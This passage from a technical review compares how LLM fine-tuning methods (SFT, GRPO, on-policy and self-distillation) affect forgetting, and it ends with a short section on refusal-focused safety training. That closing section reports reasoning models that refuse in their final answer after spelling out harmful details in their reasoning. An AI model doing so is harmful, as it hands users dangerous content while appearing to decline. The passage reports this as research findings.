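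Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the policy's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out which of these differences protects old skills.

| | Answers from the current policy | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 REINFORCE | SFT |
| Correct and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. Its 1–0 version gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers the policy has just written. It retained old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, whose rejected answers came from another model, behaved like SFT. Retention therefore seems to depend on training on the policy's own text rather than on using wrong answers, at least on this task. Lai and colleagues, who had reported the same gap between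 SFT and reinforcement learning, attributed it to how the algorithm computes and uses advantages.

### Why on-policy training stays close to the reference

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and one wrong answer with probability 0.5. Two policies can both be always correct, and so earn full reward, but differ in their divergence from the reference model. If a policy reweights the correct answers in proportion, their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and its policy-first KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69 nats. If it instead imitates a demonstrator who always gives the rarer correct answer, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

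Any always-correct policy here has a divergence of at least 0.69 from the reference. In general, if the reference passes the check with probability p, the smallest possible divergence for an always-correct policy is −ln p, and only the policy that keeps the reference's relative proportions among correct answers reaches it. SFT has no tendency to find this policy, because it trains the model to match the demonstrations, whatever their proportions.

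Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training finds it under certain conditions. They treat training as a series of rounds in which the policy writes answers, the check discards the wrong ones, and training refits the policy to the rest. The theorem requires a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and an almost exact refit in every round. It also requires the available policies to form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class that neural networks do not in general belong to. This family must include an always-correct policy, but every policy in it must give every answer some probability. These two requirements conflict if read literally, so the theorem only makes sense as a statement about a limit that training approaches.

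The exact refit is the least realistic condition, because in practice training takes only one or a few gradient steps on a batch before sampling again. These steps change the ratio between the correct answers. An exact policy-gradient step raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to that answer's current probability, so in the example the common answer's logit rises four times as fast as the rare one's. If training adjusts the three logits directly in very small steps, the common answer goes from 4 times as likely as the rare one at the start to about 10 times as likely when the policy is 90 per cent correct, and about 30 times at 99 per cent.

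The policy-first divergence at that point is 0.76 nats, still far below the 2.30 of imitating the rare answer. The argument for staying close therefore still holds, but the rare answer has dropped to about 3 per cent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. In their simplified model, training without a KL penalty leaves only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

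### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues go further and claim that forgetting depends on how far the policy has moved on the new task, regardless of the training method. Most of their evidence comes from a toy experiment. They trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. During fine-tuning, an answer counted as correct if it was odd or even to match the digit shown, so for a 6 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Like the language tasks, this one has many equally good solutions.

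Across about 500 runs per method, a quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent, and measures of change in the network's internal activations explained 52 to 55 per cent. SFT and reinforcement learning lay on the same curve. The best test of the idea was to run SFT with labels drawn from the always-correct policy nearest to the reference. This version of SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning offers no special protection against forgetting in the toy task.

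For the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71 per cent of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. That may be right, but a weaker relationship would also produce a looser fit.

The theorem and the predictor also use opposite directions of KL. In the theorem, training minimises the policy-first divergence, but the best predictor of forgetting is the reference-first one. The choice hardly matters in the toy experiment, where the policy-first version explained 93 per cent, but it can matter elsewhere. If the policy that keeps the two correct answers in proportion is trained further, and the probability of the wrong answer falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the policy-first divergence rises only from 0.64 to 0.69 nats, while the reference-first one rises from 1.61 to 2.76. By the reference-first measure,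 eliminating a model's last few mistakes is therefore a large change. It would be odd if that alone caused much forgetting, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

### Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the methods, but a much weaker connection with KL. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT used demonstrations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and GRPO used groups of 5 answers and a KL penalty. The table shows changes in percentage points for the two largest models.

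| Model | New task | SFT: new task | SFT: other tests | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

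Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with plain REINFORCE, which does not normalise rewards within a group, mostly reduced how much the models learned, and forgetting stayed low. This agrees with the four-way test and counts against the explanation by Lai and colleagues.

For two small models, Chen and colleagues also estimated the reference-first KL divergence on the new task. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss of performance on other tests in all six combinations of model and task. Between two forms of SFT, however, the one with the larger divergence lost less in four of the six. Across all runs, the correlation between divergence and loss of performance was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27 per cent of the variation. The correlation within a single task is probably stronger, because divergences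 on Countdown were often ten or more times those on the other tasks, for reasons that may be unrelated to forgetting.

The second form of SFT, which Chen and colleagues call Self-SFT, is a problem for the theory in *RL's Razor*. The original model writes five answers to each prompt, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. With unlimited samples, the best fit to this data is the always-correct policy closest to the original model, the same target that worked so well in the toy experiment. Yet Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tests after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 28.9 after ordinary SFT and 0.3 after GRPO.

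The measured divergence was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO, so the Self-SFT run ended far from its ideal target. A few long answers per prompt are a poor sample of everything the model might have written, and training on them repeatedly can make their particular wordings much more probable. This is unlikely to happen with a digit classifier, which has only ten possible labels. Knowing a method's optimal policy therefore does little to predict where an actual run will stop.

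Training on newly generated answers seems to prevent much of this forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass, SFT on the correct ones reached the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. A model trained with SFT on answers recorded during a GRPO run forgot only slightly more than one trained with GRPO, though the answers came from many versions of the model. This is useful for developers because generating answers once per pass takes less compute than generating them at every step.

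Chen and colleagues also simulated learning with simple bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning could move the second curve onto its target without moving the first, but as the target moved further away, it too began to forget. When the policy had only one curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT. The simulation is too simple to predict anything about a real model, but it shows that in principle on-policy training offers no protection against forgetting when the new behaviour is far from anything the model already does.

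### Two weaker challenges to the KL account

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the predictor on models learning facts from two sets of documents, invented news stories and biomedical texts. They correlated the KL divergence per token on the training text with losses on IFEval and MATH.

| Model | Documents | Correlation with IFEval loss | Correlation with MATH loss |
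|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the eight correlations are negative, so in those settings the runs that moved further tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction before chance became an unlikely explanation, and none does. The experiments also include no reinforcement learning, because a raw document contains nothing for a program to check. They show that the predictor isn't reliable enough to choose between six similar fine-tuning runs, but they don't show that it is wrong.

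Another of their results supports Chen and colleagues. Padmanabhan and colleagues had the original model rephrase each document, then trained it on the rephrasings, which should be more familiar to it than the original text. This did not reliably reduce forgetting. On the news stories, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from 85.5 to 75.5 after training on the original text, and to 49.9 after training on its own rephrasings. As with Self-SFT, training on text generated by the starting model was not enough to prevent forgetting.

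A study of internal mechanisms, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, goes against the KL account more directly. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued from the SFT model with a variant of GRPO. The final model retained more of its old skills than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger. They measured this divergence on the old tasks, where one would expect it to track forgetting most closely.

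They suggest that reinforcement learning preserves the model's circuits, the sets of components that carry out particular computations. To find these circuits, they searched for attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) whose activity changed the model's answers to chemistry questions. They found 297 such heads in the original model. The SFT model's circuit contained about 52 per cent of these, and the reinforcement learning model's about 68 per cent.

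The circuits include about half of all the heads, so a random set of the same size would contain about 46 per cent of the original circuit for SFT and 51 per cent for reinforcement learning. SFT's overlap is therefore only a little better than chance, and it's hard to interpret without knowing how well two searches on the same unchanged model would agree. The circuits also come from chemistry questions, the new task, so they can't directly explain what happened to commonsense reasoning or coding. Because the reinforcement learning run started from the SFT model, the study compares SFT with SFT followed by further training. The finding of better retention at larger KL is interesting, but it comes from a single model, and the paper doesn't give the size of the difference in KL.

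### How much worse SFT has to be

The table from *Retaining by Doing* compares single settings, which can make SFT look worse than necessary. Joshi and colleagues chose their settings carefully when they trained the same Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and IFEval. Their SFT runs gained nearly as much as GRPO did in the table and lost at most 1.6 points on other tests. The two papers may have used different demonstrations and tests of old skills, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The learning rate alone can't explain why their SFT results differ, since *Retaining by Doing* reports the same low rate of 0.000005 for its 8-billion-parameter model that Joshi and colleagues used on IFEval. Still, it is hard to argue that SFT on these tasks inevitably destroys old skills. GRPO's clearest advantage is on Countdown, where it gained more than twice as much as SFT.

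Some of the measured forgetting may also be a change in format. Chen and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama on AlpacaEval, which compares chat answers with those of GPT-4. Its win rate was 41.6 per cent before training, 42.0 after GRPO on Countdown, and 0.0 after SFT on Countdown. A model could keep most of its knowledge and still score zero if it answered every request as if it were an arithmetic puzzle.

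Reinforcement learning can also make a model lose old skills. Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each model wrote about 1.6 million answers over 200 steps. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's coding but did not help on every other task.

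For comparison, Cheng and colleagues ran SFT on 40,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every benchmark outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on many but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They think SFT suited Qwen better than Gemma because the demonstrations came from a model of the same family. The larger model's solutions may also have contained useful ways of reasoning that Qwen3-14B rarely produced, which on-policy training has difficulty supplying. They ran one setting per method, with an SFT learning rate 50 times that of reinforcement learning, so the results do not fairly measure the average gap between the methods, but they do show that the gap can reverse on an individual benchmark.

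In their theoretical model, an answer consists of a strategy followed by its execution. Reinforcement learning favours every strategy that works on the training problems, whereas SFT favours only those that the demonstrator used. Both kinds of training affect a new task to the extent that the model represents the new prompts and the training prompts similarly. If the favoured strategies are useless on the new task, performance drops, even with reinforcement learning. For example, a model trained on competition mathematics might learn to look for an algebraic shortcut, and then look for one in a scheduling problem that needs a long search instead.

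*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how correct demonstrations can cause errors through their wording alone. In the paper's model, each of two answers can be expressed by several words, such as "yes" and "yeah" or "no" and "nope". Each word's score is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its style, and the model outputs the word with the highest score. Suppose the right answer to a prompt is no, and both negative words score 1.0 while both positive words score 0.5. If training on correct demonstrations of a new task teaches the model to prefer "yeah" and raises its score by 0.8, to 1.3, the model will wrongly answer "yeah" to this prompt.

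A reward for correctness is the same for "yes" and "yeah". Liang and colleagues prove that a policy that starts with no preference between synonyms never develops one under exact reward training, and keeps perfect accuracy, while SFT makes errors on both the old task and the new one. The proof covers a limited period of training with unlimited data. It also assumes that the model's representations of the new prompts have a non-zero average, and that the teacher's stylistic preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. The most restrictive assumption is that the policy starts with no preference, because real models always prefer some wordings. Policy-gradient steps tend to strengthen an existing preference, just as they widened the ratio between the two correct answers from 4:1 to 30:1. Learning a preference between synonyms probably contributes to forgetting under SFT, but the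 proof doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning avoids this in a language model.

### New skills or more reliable old ones

GRPO reinforces answers that the policy has already managed to write. Whether it can extend what a model is able to do, or only makes existing abilities more reliable, is a matter of dispute. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt, then

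pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

averaged over all problems in the test. Suppose a base model solves every problem 5 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@100 is 99 per cent. After training, the model solves half the problems 90 per cent of the time and never solves the others. Pass@1 has risen to 45 per cent, while pass@100 has fallen to 50.

Yue and colleagues reported this sort of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a few attempts, and the base models did better with many. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that prolonged training could increase coverage even with many attempts. Wen and colleagues (2026) objected to judging attempts by their final answers alone, and found that requiring correct reasoning as well can change the comparison.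 Their objection matters most when models get many attempts. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would answer 64 per cent of the problems correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, mathematics training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Gemma's pass@1,024 on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell. On AIME 2025, mathematics training raised one model's coverage and lowered the other's. For Qwen on CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, adding programming problems to the training mix reversed the direction of the change.

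Pass@1,024 can rise without the model gaining a new skill. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10 per cent chance of solving it within 1,024. Raising the success rate to one in 100 makes a solution almost certain, even if the model uses a method it already had. Similarly, cutting a success rate from one in 200 to one in 20,000 reduces pass@1,024 from 99 to 5 per cent without removing the method. Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting a fixed set of strategies can raise or lower pass@k, and that the outcome depends mainly on problems whose success rate is around one in k. Pass@k is therefore a poor test of whether training created or destroyed a capability, though it is a good guide to what a user will get from k attempts.

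Cheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence by examining the solutions. They had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after mathematics training, and used a language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drops in programming. This fits the tendency of policy-gradient training to favour answers that are already common. It also qualifies Karouzos and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning straight after pretraining preserves most of a model's diversity, because answers that differ in content can still use the same method.

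At the same time, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that such strategies are new skills, because a strategy that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 44 per cent of the time. The base model could use binary search up to 17 per cent of the time, and its absence from all 16 attempts would still not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

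## Matching a teacher's token probabilities

Distillation trains one model, the student, towards matching the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to each possible next token at every position in a text. The student therefore has a separate target at each position, whereas GRPO applies the same training signal to every token in an answer. Traditionally, the teacher has been larger and more capable than the student.

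### The loss at one position

Let T(v) be the teacher's probability for token v at some position and P(v) the student's. Developers can measure the gap in either direction:

KL(T‖P) = the sum, over all tokens v, of T(v) × ln( T(v) / P(v) )

KL(P‖T) = the sum, over all tokens v, of P(v) × ln( P(v) / T(v) ).

Researchers call the teacher-first version forward KL and the student-first version reverse KL. The loss for an answer is the sum of the values at all its positions.

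In the earlier SFT example, the model gave "So" a probability of 0.7, "Hence" 0.2 and "Thus" 0.1, and a demonstration with "Hence" lowered the score of "So" in proportion to 0.7. Suppose a teacher gives the three words 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The gradient of the teacher-first loss is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, so a step lowers the score of "So" and raises the score of "Hence", each in proportion to 0.2, and leaves the score of "Thus" unchanged. SFT is the special case in which the teacher gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1. A less certain teacher's probabilities also show that "So" would have been a good choice.

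Both losses are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they train the student differently. Suppose there are just two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.5 while the student gives it 0.001. The teacher-first loss raises that token's score in proportion to 0.499, and the student-first loss raises it in proportion to only 0.007, because the student-first loss weights each token by the student's own probability. Student-first training is therefore slow to teach tokens that the student almost never writes. If the student is too small to match the teacher, student-first training can also lead it to settle on one of the teacher's several ways of answering, whereas the teacher-first loss pushes it to cover them all. Some developers use a compromise, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from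 their mixture.

### Whose text and which objective

The training text can come from the teacher or the student. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher calculates token probabilities at each position. Suppose the student writes that 7 × 8 = 54. A good teacher gives 56 a higher probability at that position, so training raises the student's probability of 56 and lowers its probability of 54. At later positions, training moves the student towards how the teacher would continue after the mistake, perhaps by correcting it.

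The choice of text is separate from the choice of objective, as the table shows.

| Objective | Text from elsewhere | The student's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one given token | SFT on demonstrations | SFT on freshly written correct answers |
| Closeness to a teacher's probabilities | Distillation on the teacher's text | On-policy distillation |
| Reward for a whole answer | Reinforcement learning on recorded answers | GRPO |

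*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* found little forgetting in the top and bottom cells of the right-hand column, so it was natural to expect little forgetting with on-policy distillation too.

### Demonstrations in the teacher's prompt

A stronger teacher is not always available, so two papers from January 2026 use the same model as both teacher and student, and give the teacher extra information in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the extra information is an expert's answer to the same question, with an instruction to the teacher to write its own answer. The student's prompt contains only the question. The student writes one answer, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

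This can work only if a model with a demonstration in its prompt solves the task while still writing much as it did before. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a tool-use task. The model got 42 per cent of the calls right without demonstrations and 100 per cent with them. Each demonstration contained the right call, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but they also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found the reasoning valid in every one. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

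The table gives their results for three new tasks. The old-test score is an average over six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval, and was 65.5 before training.

| New task | Before | SFT: new task | SDFT: new task | SFT: old tests | SDFT: old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

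SDFT learned more and forgot less on all three. However, IFEval fell from 74.3 to 66.8 after science training, a sizeable loss that isn't visible in the average because HumanEval rose. The figures probably also overstate how much SFT forgets, since Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by new-task performance alone. When Joshi and colleagues took retention into account in choosing SFT settings for the same model, it gained 25.1 points on a tool-use test and lost 1.4 elsewhere. SDFT gained 27.7 and lost 0.1. If the two tests are comparable, SDFT is still ahead, but by much less than in the table.

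When one model learned the three tasks in turn, SDFT largely preserved the earlier skills, whereas SFT quickly lost them. SDFT also preserved Olmo-3-7B-Think's long chains of reasoning, even though the medical demonstrations contained none. SFT shortened the model's answers from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent. SDFT kept the answers at about 4,200 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent.

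To test whether a good teacher was enough, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on text the same teacher wrote, using either SFT or a KL loss. Both groups did better than students trained with SFT on the expert demonstrations, but worse than those trained with SDFT. This comparison measured performance on the new task, so it supports the claim that on-policy text helps students learn more, but doesn't directly show that it reduces forgetting.

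SDFT is derived from the student-first loss, but the teacher-first loss reportedly worked best in practice, which fits the point about rare tokens. SDFT takes about four times as long to train as SFT, and it needs a model that makes good use of a demonstration. On the science task, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion. Students sometimes picked up phrases that only made sense for the teacher, such as an opening that referred to a text missing from the student's prompt. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly removed these phrases.

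### Feedback in the teacher's prompt

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which needs no expert. The student makes several attempts at a problem, as in GRPO. The teacher's prompt also includes a correct attempt from the same group, if there is one, and any error message the student's program produced.

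In one of their examples, the question asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the student writes code that includes n. The feedback is that n should be left out. With this feedback in its prompt, the same model gives lower probabilities to the few tokens that extend the range to n, and roughly the same probabilities as before to the rest. With the student-first loss, each possible token v gets the advantage

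advantage of v = ln( T(v) / P(v) ).

A token with a probability of 0.2 under the student and 0.4 under the teacher has an advantage of +0.69, and one with 0.7 under the student and 0.5 under the teacher has an advantage of −0.34. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from a group in which every attempt failed, because it can use the error messages.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on recent LiveCodeBench problems. SDPO raised its score from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, and GRPO to 41.2. The average on four other measures, covering instruction following, writing and knowledge, fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and 41.8 with GRPO. They conclude that SDPO offers the better trade-off. The model clearly learned more with SDPO, but a 0.6-point difference is weak evidence that it forgets less. Even SFT on the teacher's correct answers, the off-policy alternative, only lowered the average to 41.4, so this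 setting was not a demanding test of retention.

### Four tasks in sequence

Training on a sequence of different tasks is a harder test. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order, once with GRPO and once with SDPO. The SDPO run in the table kept the teacher's weights frozen. Scores are percentages, and the model received no training on the last two tests.

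| Test | Before | GRPO: after mathematics | GRPO: after all four | SDPO: after mathematics | SDPO: after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | 32.7 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 56.4 | 34.4 |
| Science | 50.5 | 51.3 | 61.9 | 47.4 | 70.7 |
| Tool use | 48.9 | 50.5 | 57.7 | 52.1 | 9.9 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 57.6 | 61.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 81.6 | 80.8 | 89.5 | 74.5 | 72.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 86.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 85.5 | 84.2 |

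SDPO was well ahead in mathematics after the first stage, then lost almost all of its gain. GRPO finished above the original model on every test, and its mathematics score kept rising after mathematics training ended.

Forgetting explains only part of SDPO's collapse in tool use. The score fell from 48.5 to 37.4 during tool-use training itself, then to 9.9 during coding training. The same tool-use training had raised the score to 55.5 when it started from the original model. The first two stages had evidently left the model unable to learn tool use through SDPO.

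The mathematics result is also odd, because SDPO on science alone raised the AIME score to 55.6, almost as high as SDPO on mathematics did. Much of the gain therefore can't have come from mathematical knowledge in the training problems. Perhaps the model learned something more general, such as reaching an answer before running out of space, and later lost it.

How much SDPO lowered scores depended on the model. With Olmo-3-7B-Think, SDPO's average over ten tests ended at 45.6, close to the original 46.0, while GRPO's rose to 59.9. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after three tasks, the average over eight tests fell from 51.6 to 11.6 with SDPO and rose to 71.8 with GRPO, while SFT scored zero on every test. SDPO can therefore retain more than SFT, as the January papers report, but still far less than GRPO.

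The comparison is not quite even, however. Wang and colleagues took their learning rates from the SDPO paper, so SDPO's was ten times GRPO's. Each SDPO step also used 32 questions, against 8 for GRPO. The learning rate strongly affected forgetting in SFT, so these settings may explain some of SDPO's early lead and some of its later losses. Plotting a trade-off frontier for each method would show how much they contributed.

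### Why the denser signal did damage

Wang and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the teacher's weights. Both January papers found that training becomes unstable if the teacher is simply the current student, so they usually let the teacher follow slowly:

new teacher weights = (1 − α) × old teacher weights + α × student weights.

With α at 5 per cent, the student's recent weights make up about 40 per cent of the teacher after ten steps. When trained on mathematics alone, SDPO with this α scored 34.4 per cent on AIME, compared with 56.0 per cent with α at 1 per cent and 56.4 per cent with a frozen teacher. In the four-task sequence, it scored close to zero on every test from the third stage onwards.

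The collapsed model endlessly repeated the formatting command that draws a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science prompts had asked for boxed answers, but the tool-use prompts asked for a different format. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loop in which the student overuses a token, the teacher inherits this tendency through its weights and gives the token a high probability, and the next update makes the student use it even more. The loop reinforces a frequent token many times within one answer. Putting coding third prevented the total collapse, although tool use still fell below 1 per cent. Ignoring a random 75 per cent of tokens also preserved some skills.

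The run in the table used a frozen teacher, so a moving teacher cannot explain the declines. The quality of the individual targets may explain them instead. The standard runs applied the loss only to the final answer, not to the reasoning before it. Including the reasoning gave the student many more targets, but on mathematics it lowered the AIME score from 56.4 to 38.1. Long reasoning contains false starts and verbal habits that have little to do with whether the answer is right, and the loss reinforces them along with the useful steps. In tool use, where reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, including it raised the score on a second tool-use test from 76.0 to 80.6 and improved mathematics, but lowered scores in science, coding and general knowledge.

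SDPO also changed the weights more than GRPO did, and the change was largest when the loss covered the reasoning. The tenfold difference in learning rate could explain at least part of the gap between the two methods, but not the differences among the SDPO runs, which all used the same rate.

The theoretical part of the argument does not depend on these settings. *RL's Razor* describes a tendency of reward training to stay near the closest policy that succeeds. A teacher's probabilities need not be near that policy, even on text that the student wrote. In the earlier example, the original model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.5. If the teacher's prompt contains the rarer solution, the teacher might give the same answers 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, in that order. Its policy-first KL divergence from the original model would be 0.83 nats. A policy that is right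 equally often but keeps the two correct answers in their original proportion, at 0.72 and 0.18, has a divergence of 0.37 nats.

Wang and colleagues prove that the excess, here 0.46 nats, always equals the KL divergence of the teacher's target from that closest policy. So even though the teacher's targets are applied to the student's own text, the objective determines which policy they train the student towards. The proof covers the target, not actual training runs, and real GRPO runs also drift from the closest policy. To conclude that excess divergence means more forgetting, they have to assume that forgetting always increases with divergence on the new task, and the evidence for that is mixed.

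In the single-task experiments, SDPO did the most harm on tests moderately different from the training task, and mostly improved scores on tests that were very similar or very different. Forgetting therefore does not simply increase with the difference between tasks. Scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, fell after SDPO on each of the four tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a test is close enough to the training task for the new habits to carry over, but too different for them to help. A developer who checks only the trained skill and a few very different ones could miss this damage.

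### Steadier teachers and smaller targets

To address the problem of a moving teacher, Wang and colleagues propose updating it at intervals and freezing it in between. The table compares versions of this method after training on mathematics alone. Replacing 40 per cent of the teacher with the student every ten steps brings in about as much of the student as replacing 5 per cent at every step.

| Teacher | AIME | GPQA | Logic puzzles | Average of five tests |
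|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 | 67.4 |
| Frozen | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 | 71.9 |
| 5% at every step | 34.4 | 55.9 | 73.7 | 65.3 |
| 40% every ten steps | 55.0 | 59.0 | 73.5 | 71.8 |
| Full copy every ten steps | 57.5 | 60.9 | 74.7 | 72.9 |

Refreshing the teacher at intervals brings the mathematics score back up, so the score fell because the teacher was changing constantly, not because it was recent. The effect on old skills is much weaker, and even the best version scores 7 points below the original model on logic puzzles. None of these figures comes from the four-task sequence, where the frozen teacher did so badly.

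Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026) change the target instead. Their method, *iSDFT*, builds on SDFT but moves the student only part of the way to the teacher at each token. The target Q is

Q(v) = P(v)^(1−λ) × T(v)^λ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With λ at 0 the target is the student itself, and with λ at 1 it is the full teacher. If λ is 0.5 in the example with "So", "Hence" and "Thus", the target is about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10, so "Hence" rises from 0.20 towards 0.29 instead of 0.40.

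The developer does not set λ directly. Training requires the average of ln(T(v)/P(v)) under the target to reach a chosen budget, and picks the distribution closest to the student that meets it. The necessary λ therefore differs from token to token. This limits each step but not the whole journey, because the next target starts from wherever the student has got to. Khamis and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the student's divergence from a frozen copy of the original model:

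loss = KL(Q‖P) + μ × KL(original‖P).

In tests of four models on two new tasks, iSDFT learned more than SDFT in seven of the eight combinations and the same amount in the other. On the old benchmarks, 73 per cent of its scores stayed within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52 per cent for the best alternative. These figures don't show how far the other 27 per cent fell, and two tasks are a much milder test than the sequence of tasks on which SDPO failed. The gain in retention may also come more from the penalty than from the smaller targets, since only the penalty refers to the original model.

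## Safety training: teaching a model to refuse

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. It uses the objective of SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning, so it has the side effects of whichever method the developer chooses.

### Refusals, comparisons and graded reasoning

In the SFT version, each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. If the model reasons before it answers, the example also includes that reasoning, which is what varies most between datasets. DirectRefusal repeats the same short reasoning in every example. SafeChain contains long reasoning written by a stronger model. STAR-1 contains reasoning about how a written safety policy applies to each request. Recent datasets of this kind have only about 1,000 examples.

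In the preference version of safety training, the model learns from comparisons of safe and unsafe answers. But a reasoning model can refuse in its final answer after spelling out harmful details in its reasoning. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes training on ranked lists of answers, with separate losses for the reasoning and the final answer. Without the loss on reasoning, the reasoning was still unsafe in 29 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the test.

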